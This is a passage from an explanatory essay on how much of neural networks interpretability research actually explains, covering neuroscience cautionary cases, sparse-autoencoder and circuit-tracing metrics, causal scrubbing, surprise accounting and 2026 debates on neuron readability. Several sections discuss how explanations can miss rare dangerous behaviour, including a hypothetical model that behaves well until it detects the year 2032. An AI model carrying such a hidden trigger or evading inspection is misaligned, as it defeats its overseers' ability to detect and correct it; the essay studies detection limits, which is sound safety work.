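Researchers can also overestimate their understanding by finding things that aren't there. Functional MRI, a common brain-scanning method, tracks changes linked to blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling.

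A scan has about 130,000 voxels. If researchers test each one separately and accept any result that chance would produce only once in a thousand tests, they should expect about 130 false alarms. Bennett and colleagues also required active voxels to form a group of at least three, and still found one group in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, both groups disappeared, even at much looser thresholds. The journal *NeuroImage* published 260 relevant studies in 2008, and 67 of them made no such correction.

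The dead salmon was a good null model because everyone knew it had no brain activity to detect. In a living volunteer, no one knows beforehand which effects are real, so Bennett and colleagues couldn't say how many of the findings not corrected for multiple comparisons were false. They also warned that correction can remove real effects. The simplest method does this because it treats neighbouring voxels as independent, when their signals mostly rise and fall together.

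A later project tested whether researchers who did correct their results would agree. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked whether the data supported nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For three others 5.7% did, and for the remaining five between 21.4% and 37.1% did. At least four teams supported each hypothesis, so a reader who saw only one team's paper could have believed any of the nine.

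Before releasing the results, the organisers ran prediction markets in which researchers traded on the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis, and earned money for being right. The final prices averaged 59.9% among researchers who had analysed the data and 69.0% among those who hadn't, while the actual average was about 28%. Both groups expected more than twice as many positive findings as there were. This is one of the few direct measurements of working scientists' overconfidence about their own field.

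The people who had analysed the data ranked the hypotheses almost exactly right (a correlation of 0.96), but expected all of them to do better than they did. The organisers advise caution because there were only nine hypotheses. The traders were also predicting what other teams would report, not judging how well they themselves understood the brain.

The field may also have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the project. Each team produced a map of the whole brain before deciding whether the activity in one region was strong enough to count. Most of these maps were similar, and when the organisers pooled them they found clear agreement about where the brain was active. *Go Figure* criticises other papers for overwhelmingly citing the project as evidence of disagreement and overlooking this agreement. Two similar maps can give opposite answers if they fall on either side of a threshold,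 just as students with marks of 49 and 51 can fail and pass. But thresholds don't fully explain the disagreement, because the answers still varied about as much when the organisers applied one rule to every map, and some teams had made mistakes in their models that nearly reversed the pattern in their maps.

Agreement between groups doesn't prove they are right, either. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar project on a method that measures brain activity with infrared light. At least 80% of groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses. But groups mostly rejected the hypotheses with weaker support in earlier research, even though the organisers expected those to be true.

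### Are neural networks easier?

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Researchers can record every activation exactly, change any of them, and run as many identical copies as they can afford.

This access does avoid some of neuroscience's errors. Researchers can record every neuron, including those that rarely fire, so the first number in Olshausen's multiplication could be 100%. A network can process the same input twice with the same result, so researchers don't have to argue about how much of its activity is noise. They can also repeat the dead salmon test by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons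 because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks.

But Jonas and Kording's methods failed on the chip, even though it also had every advantage on Potts's list and was far smaller than a language model. In Potts's defence, Jonas and Kording deliberately used only the kinds of analysis that neuroscientists use. An engineer with the same simulator could have run one-instruction programs on the chip and watched which circuits responded. Interpretability researchers can do something similar with inputs that differ in a single word. Full access helps most when researchers use it for experiments that they couldn't do on a brain.

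Potts's point that people built these systems is weaker than it sounds, because a network's developers choose only its layout and how to train it, whereas the 6502's designers chose its registers and adders. This difference also limits what we can learn about networks from the chip. Because engineers designed the chip, we know there was a simple explanation that Jonas and Kording missed. A trained network may not have one, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect, so researchers who fail to find one may be seeing the network accurately and understand it better than they think.

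Even with full access to a network, researchers can't try every input. Olshausen notes that an 8 × 8 pixel patch with 64 shades of grey has 2<sup>384</sup> possible versions, which is more than 10<sup>100</sup>. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens. Researchers can record every neuron on every prompt they try and still never find a prompt that makes the "Colorado" neuron respond to a tornado.

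The 70 teams had identical data and disagreed because they analysed it differently, so perfect copies wouldn't have helped them. Two interpretability teams with the same weights can disagree for the same reason.

Backup mechanisms make both brains and neural networks harder to study. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, explain that brain circuits keep working even when their properties change a great deal, which makes Granger causality fail as a way to infer connections. Suppose a neural network has two parts, either of which can do a certain job alone. Switching off one at a time changes nothing, so a researcher who tests parts individually will conclude that neither matters. She would have to switch off both. A computer might get through all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 parts, but there are more than 166 million groups of three.

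Even after many such tests, two incompatible explanations may fit the results equally well. In that case neither is identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than false alarms, because correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve it. More targeted interventions can rule out some of the rival explanations, and researchers who study neural networks are much better able to do this than neuroscientists.

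Interpretability researchers still lack a correct explanation to check their results against, which is what allowed Jonas and Kording to see their own failure. Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods first on artificial systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers can do this with fairly little effort by building small networks whose weights they set by hand, as Olah and colleagues did when they imitated a curve detector. They have little reason to trust a method on a large language model if it can't recover an algorithm they put in a network themselves. Even a successful test would only show that the method works on small, tidy networks, which a large trained network may not resemble.

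## How can the unexplained part of a network be measured?

Olshausen had to guess how much of V1 had gone unrecorded, but researchers can record every activation in a neural network. They can therefore compare an explanation with the network itself and calculate its explained share, the fraction of the network or its behaviour that the explanation accounts for under a stated measure. The rest is the unexplained part. Researchers use several measures, and the same explanation can score 98% on one and 10% on another.

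### Variance explained

A sparse autoencoder also turns its features back into a copy of the original activations, but the copy is never perfect. Variance explained compares the copy's errors with the errors of someone who guesses the average activation every time. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) gives the formula:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

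Suppose a neuron's activations on three inputs are 2, 4 and 6, and the autoencoder's copies are 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The average activation is 4, so the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The autoencoder explains 1 − 2/8, or 75%, of the variance.

With thousands of neurons, researchers must also decide how to combine the results. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and the copy captures 90% of the first and none of the second. Pooling the two gives 90/101, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 45%. This kind of choice can change a published result. In *stefanhex's shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim tested k-means, a much cruder method that sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. He had to correct his figures, mainly because of how he had defined explained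 variance. After the correction, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. He concluded that this was evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. Still, since such a crude method can reach 80%, that score is weak evidence that someone has found the concepts a network uses.

An autoencoder can get a perfect reconstruction score without helping anyone understand the network. In the OpenAI study *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would then reproduce every activation exactly, using one active feature at a time. Variance also doesn't measure importance, because a pattern that varies a great deal may have no effect on the output, while a faint one may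 determine it.

### Loss recovered

To find out whether the errors matter, researchers can replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure the loss. They usually compare the result with what happens when they set the layer's activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with copy − original loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

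Suppose a hypothetical network has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 when the layer is zeroed and to 2.037 when the copy is used instead. The loss recovered is 1 − (2.037 − 2.0)/(10 − 2.0), or 99.5%.

Most of that score comes from the choice of baseline. Zeroing a whole layer damages the network so badly that almost any substitute for the layer scores well by comparison. If the researchers had instead replaced the layer with its average activation, and the loss had risen only to 4, the same autoencoder would have scored 1 − 0.037/2, or 98.15%. The unexplained share would have been four times as large. Scores that use different baselines therefore can't be compared.

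In the written debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris, 2023), the critics objected that an explanation with a high score may leave out everything that makes a model clever. They said that GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, is already most of the way from a broken network to GPT-4 by this kind of measure. Both models can predict basic grammar and common phrases, which account for most of the improvement. An explanation that covered only what GPT-2 small can do would score well on GPT-4 and miss nearly everything people want explained.

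### Effective compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much computing power (compute) someone would need to train an ordinary model that is as bad as the one with the copy inserted. To answer, they need a scaling curve, which relates a model's loss to the compute used in training. Suppose the curve for the invented network is:

L = 1.7 + 0.3 × (C/C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.05</sup>

Here L is the loss, C<sub>0</sub> is the compute that the developers actually used, and C is any other amount. When C equals C<sub>0</sub>, the loss is 2.0. With a tenth of the compute, the last factor is 0.1<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 1.122, and the loss is 1.7 + 0.3 × 1.122 = 2.037, the same as the loss with the copy inserted. So the autoencoder that recovers 99.5% of the loss also raises the network's loss to that of a network trained with a tenth of the compute.

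The real figures for GPT-4 were very similar. When Gao and colleagues inserted the copy from their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, they recovered 98.2% of the loss that zeroing the layer would add. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. These figures date from 2024, and both the model and the autoencoder are now old, so they aren't estimates for current models. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the result to illustrate the problem. It narrowed the gap by adjusting the language model slightly to suit the autoencoder, but the autoencoder then explains a slightly different model.

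Effective compute is harder to inflate than loss recovered, but it depends on the curve. If the lowest achievable loss in the example were 1.5 instead of 1.7 (with 0.5 replacing 0.3 to keep the original loss at 2.0), the same copy would correspond to 24% of the compute instead of 10%. Because such curves are flat, a small rise in loss can mean a large loss of ability. Without a curve for Goodfire's model, we can't tell whether the 2.9% rise in loss after switching off most neuron activations reflects a small or large loss of ability.

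A score of 10% of the compute also does not mean that researchers understand 10% of the network, because the test itself may cause part of the drop in performance. The later layers receive activations unlike those in training, and may handle them badly even if the copy contains all the important information. Neel Nanda, who defended interpretability in the debate, made this argument about ablations in general. The critics replied that a wrong explanation is a simpler reason for a poor score. Nanda suggested retraining the later layers, which could help to show which reason applies in a particular case, since the layers should adapt more easily to unfamiliar activations than to missing information.

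### What the autoencoder leaves out

Researchers can also study the errors themselves. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used 329 autoencoders to copy activations from three open language models from Google and Meta. They subtracted the copies from the real activations and tried to predict what was left.

They found that a simple weighted sum of a token's activations generally predicted 70–95% of the variation in how large the error would be. Similar sums predicted roughly half of the error itself, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. So researchers can estimate beforehand how much an autoencoder will miss on each token. In this narrow respect, they can be as well calibrated as Chloe, who knew she would get only 10 predictions right.

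The part of the error that weighted sums couldn't predict is more worrying. With a fixed number of active features, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew. If this trend continues, no dictionary will be large enough to remove it. Similarly, with 32 active features per token, the scaling formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 levels off at about 20% of the variance unexplained, however many features the dictionary contains.

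The network seems to use this remainder, even though it doesn't break down neatly into features. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. This suggests that the remainder contains fewer undiscovered ordinary features than the predictable part. But when the experimenters put each part back into the network, both reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

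These results come from mid-sized models, and in some other layers the persistent unexplained part shrank slightly as the autoencoders grew. A different kind of dictionary might capture it. Engels and colleagues predicted some of it from the features of earlier layers, so part of what looks inexplicable in one layer may have an explanation in another.

### A copy is not an explanation

All the measures so far count every feature in the dictionary as explained, whether or not anyone knows what it stands for. An autoencoder could recover 100% of the loss with 16 million features that nobody understands.

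Automated tests can also overrate labels. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly on an automated test because the feature was active only on that word. But the label was too broad, since most uses of "stop" didn't activate the feature. The score depended mainly on whether a label covered the cases where the feature was active, and barely dropped if the label also covered cases where it wasn't.

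A stricter test is to run the network on the explanations alone. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-2. They automatically described each feature as a list of short word patterns, then replaced its real activation with the value predicted from that description. In the best case, the network still predicted text better than a model that predicts each token from only the one before it, but it lost most of what the autoencoder had captured. The descriptions were deliberately simple, so better ones would have done better. Even so, this experiment comes much closer to measuring what people understand than the 98.2% figure does, because a feature contributes only what its description can predict.

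### How much of a computation can researchers trace?

A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how a network gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a replacement model in which features stand in for the neurons of every layer. For each prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

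Errors in early layers can add up in later ones. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so the rate of agreement on all text might well be higher.

To correct for this, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to each graph, which contain the difference between the real activations and the copy. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its influence on the output shows how much the graph leaves out. Two scores summarize this. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of influence on each part of the graph that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on important parts. If each step in a chain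 of three gets 80% of its input from features, completeness is 80%, but only 51% of the influence (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) avoids error nodes along the whole chain. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, from late 2025, reports a similar difference for two prompts about capital cities, with average scores of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

The graphs have gaps that neither score includes. Language models use a process called attention to select which earlier tokens to draw information from. Ameisen and colleagues take these selections as given, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When they gave a model the letter N and asked it to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect that it mainly affected attention, where their method couldn't detect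 it. They also prune the graphs to make them readable, which typically removes nine tenths of the parts and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is a judgement that depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them. It is not the share of the network explained, because they add that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. If a successful graph captured a tenth of the mechanism, a multiplication like Olshausen's would put the explained share at 2.5%.

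The researchers also couldn't always tell whether their method had missed something or the model hadn't done it. In about half of the poems they studied, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have had no feature for the planned word. If the model was improvising, counting those poems as unexplained would understate what the researchers know.

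Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* later confirmed that the method can find real structure in a language model. It also found hints that different replacement models may break down the same mechanism differently. If so, two teams could report the same coverage but describe what they covered differently.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests explanations like those that attribution graphs suggest. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation implies which changes inside a network shouldn't matter, so researchers can make all of those changes at once and see whether the network still works.

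Suppose a network reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C is irrelevant. She runs the network on the numbers 5, 6, 7. If she is right, she can replace A's activation with the one it has for 8, 0, 4 without changing the network's answer, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. She can also replace C's activation with the one from any other input. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps at random throughout the network, then measures the loss. If A also kept track of whether the first number was even, and the network used that information, the swaps would destroy it and the loss would rise.

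Redwood Research tests part of a network by replacing its activations with those from other inputs, because using zeros or averages can mislead. The network may never have encountered a zero there during training, so its response to one is weak evidence of what that part normally does.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small network that checks whether a sequence of parentheses balances, using an explanation they had already worked out by other means. A rough version of the explanation named the important parts and what each one checks. It scored 88% with added detail about one check, 84% with added detail about another, and 72% with both. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more ways to fail. A researcher can therefore get a high score by keeping the explanation vague.

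The 72% also needs careful interpretation, because the baseline for 0% was the loss after shuffling the correct answers, which is very high for a confident network. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have done better, with a loss of 0.57. But the explanation may still have been largely right, because the network was so confident that a few mistakes raised its loss a lot. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* says that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly an aid for comparing explanations.

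Used that way, the test helped Redwood Research see where to improve an explanation of parts of language models that seem to continue repeated sequences. If "Ana Silva" appears earlier in a text and "Ana" appears again, these parts make "Silva" more likely. The simplest explanation of how they do this in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the performance. After Redwood Research revised the explanation to let the parts compare three tokens in a row instead of one, and made some other changes, the figure rose to 86%. Anyone who had accepted the simplest explanation would have overestimated their understanding.

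Causal scrubbing can give a false explanation a perfect score. If scrubbing lowers the loss by 0.3 on half of the inputs and raises it by 0.3 on the other half, the average loss doesn't change and the explanation scores 100%. Checking the loss on each input separately would reveal the problem. Properties that always occur together in the data are harder to deal with. If the sentences about Paris are the only sentences in French in the test set, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a detector for Paris from a detector for French.

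Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped to develop it, later gave several reasons: it is awkward to set up, researchers care too little about whether explanations are faithful, and "it makes your explanations look bad", because in his view they are. Redwood Research gave up interpretability partly because of the results. Another researcher replied that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, as on a clock) had held up quite well. So low scores aren't inevitable, at least for small networks with simple tasks.

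### Surprise accounting

A vague explanation can score well on causal scrubbing, and an enormous dictionary can score well on variance explained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a measure that takes both accuracy and length into account. It described this measure, surprise accounting, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024):

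total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of one fair coin flip. A lower total is better. Each arbitrary detail in an explanation adds surprise, so it has to remove at least as much elsewhere to avoid raising the total.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs and a complicated arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible combinations of inputs. To someone with no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips in a row landing heads.

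Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This takes one bit to describe, because the gate could have been an AND. The surprise of each TRUE falls to log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, which makes 106.25 bits for all 256. Next, they notice a pattern in the NOT gates, which takes another 15 bits to describe and raises the expected rate of TRUE only to about 78%. Finally, they see that each AND in the top half of the circuit matches an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. This takes seven more bits to describe and explains why the output is always TRUE, since the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half and the last gate needs only one of them to be TRUE.

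| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise remaining (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row shows how hard it can be to judge progress from a score. Noticing the NOT gates improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit, even though it was most of what was needed to find the full answer. A researcher who stopped there would have thought that 107 bits was about the best possible score.

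ARC knew it could stop looking for a better explanation at 23 bits because it had built the circuit, choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its opposite. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This would help with the problem Lillicrap and Kording raised, that a network may have no short explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts and nothing shorter accounts for its answers, the list is a good enough explanation. None of the other measures can show whether a researcher has missed something or found all there is.

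Nobody can yet do this accounting for a large language model. ARC said in 2024 that the accounting for many of its own explanations was still "somewhat ambiguous or informal". In a later talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC gave a different formal definition, called the matching sampling principle, of what mechanistic interpretability should achieve. ARC now aims to predict what a network will do by analysing its mechanism, at least as efficiently as by running it many times.

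Judged by that aim, the unexplained part of today's models is very large. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) observes that anyone can test how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems, but nobody can calculate that rate from how the model works. He thinks an explanation exists in principle, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

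### Why a small remainder can matter most

Most of these measures are averages, and rare behaviour barely affects an average. Suppose the invented network does something dangerous on one token in a million, which is about 1,000 times a day if people use it for a billion tokens a day. If an explanation misses this behaviour, adding 10 to the loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.00001. The explanation still recovers 99.9999% of the loss, and it scores 99.93% on the stricter scale of effective compute.

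In the 2023 debate, critics of interpretability roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word statistics might perform only as well as GPT-3.5. By that estimate, an explanation that recovered 90% might cover only things that were never a safety concern. Nanda found this point compelling but doubted that every explanation needs to reach 99%. He suspected that much of the difference between the two models lies in a few crucial places, and thought that explaining an important part of what a model does, or the gist of it, could be useful. But he agreed that listing all of a model's features to rule out deception would require something like 99.9%.

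Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method would very probably miss computations that matter for safety, so they say that failing to find a problem should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model.

The unexplained part of a network can also become more important after researchers measure it. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) considers failures too rare to appear in any random sample of tests. A change in the world or in how people use a model can make such failures common. His example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. An explanation that left out this behaviour could score perfectly on every measure that averages over text from before then. Hilton thinks researchers have a better chance of estimating such risks by examining a model's internals than by testing its outputs, and his team has tried several methods on language models with one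 to four layers. To handle rare cases, ARC had earlier suggested adjusting an explanation to concentrate on them, and was also considering measures other than surprise accounting.

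## Why do expert estimates of what is understood run from under 0.01% to about 90%?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) in one language model have a single main job. Within days Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. They could both be right, because Cammarata was counting parts whose role someone can name, while Hilton was judging how well anyone understands the whole.

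### A new reading of old evidence

Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October and called it a working hypothesis. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". The essay also drew attention because Cammarata had helped produce the evidence he now rejects.

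The best-known piece of that evidence is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article on the essay. On this reading, the neuron detects one feature, and it seemed to detect several only because researchers described it with the names of objects. If he is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes elsewhere, such as on a shirt collar, and should respond less to a cat or car whose V is hidden. Even so, later layers still receive a similar number from this neuron for a cat and a car, so they need other neurons to tell the two apart.

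Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in that combination so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron does so, and he knows of no other published circuit with the expected structure. This removes an important argument for superposition, but it doesn't show that language models lack it.

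Cammarata's retrained image models provide better evidence, because they come from a controlled comparison. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with the same size and training data, but added newer design features that other developers had invented to help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

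He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have contained the strangest mixtures.

These results count against superposition as the cause of InceptionV1's messy neurons. They don't show whether superposition causes messy neurons in language models, which have a much wider task than sorting photographs. "Easy to interpret" is also Cammarata's own judgement. The original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so finding out whether a particular network is readable requires examining that network.

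Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that, as training continues. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

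This explanation needs a limit, because an imaginative researcher can connect almost any two things in a few steps. The neuron that usually responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes could have started with one and come to respond to the other through the weather of the Great Plains, or the two could share it by accident. Researchers can check this if they saved copies of the model at different stages of training, since one of the copies should show the intermediate step if there was one. Even then, the history explains why two things share a neuron but doesn't predict what else the neuron will come to respond to.

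### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Another 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters (the numbers set during training), such as Kimi K3.

He contrasts this with two results from 2023. An OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in a small model 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* said that individual neurons had no consistent relationship to a network's behaviour.

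The models, the tools and the standards all changed between the 1.7% and 90% estimates, so the rise doesn't measure how much more readable networks have become. Some of the rise corrects earlier underestimates. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to do several unrelated things. In many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The automated tool missed this because it used only the preceding text, which made the neuron seem harder to understand than it was.

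The 90% also depends on what researchers count as a single topic. At weaker activations, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and to people around him. The score is higher if these count as one topic than if they count as several. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

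### Goodfire's tests

A companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed on 10 November. It names three ways neurons could have turned out to be unreadable. They might rarely play an identifiable role on their own, they might respond to inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire. The researchers tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

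This model is a mixture of experts, which means that it divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They didn't change the "shared" expert, which processes every token. The loss was 2.9% higher than in the intact model.

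So the model depends mostly on its strongest activations, at least for ordinary text. That makes the researchers' work easier, because they can ignore most of what happens on any one token. But ranking 4,096 numbers doesn't require knowing what they stand for, so the result doesn't show that anyone understands the 320 that remain.

The researchers studied what the neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped each neuron's uses into modes, or kinds of role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that what counts as one concept is partly a choice.

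For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also fires for Utah. A harder test would replace the random text with passages chosen to resemble the ones that activate the neuron.

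A judge with high accuracy can also produce many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is correct for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The judge will identify 95 of the 100, but will also predict firing in 4,995 passages where the neuron doesn't fire. Less than 2% of its positive predictions will be correct. Goodfire's judge may make far fewer false alarms than this, but we can't tell from the 95% figure alone.

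*Sparse Transformer* (2026) ran a similar test on a network designed to have few active neurons. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. It got 86.6% right, which was 43% better than for an ordinary network with the same loss. That implies about 61% for the ordinary network, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary neurons can therefore look barely readable in one study and highly readable in another. Better describers, a different model and easier comparisons could each account for part of the difference.

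Goodfire's simulation test is a more demanding test of a description. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, then had the judge use the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If only half of the damage were repairable, the simulation would have repaired 36.5% of the total.

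The result also covers only one neuron at a time, with the rest of the network intact. If thousands of neurons were simulated together, small errors could add up, as they did when Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 on descriptions of its features. Still, predicting activations well enough to repair a model is much stronger evidence of understanding than giving a neuron a plausible label. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

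### Judging neurons by their outputs

Support also came from outside Goodfire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. An automated description of when it fires didn't mention John.

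Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a share of occasions, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's share of poles. A neuron could contribute two unrelated concepts on different occasions but never both at once.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. If the meaning changed at every layer, researchers would need a new dictionary for each one. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

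*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applies neurons to safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These are gains in prediction and control, the two senses of "understand" that don't require a full account of the mechanism.

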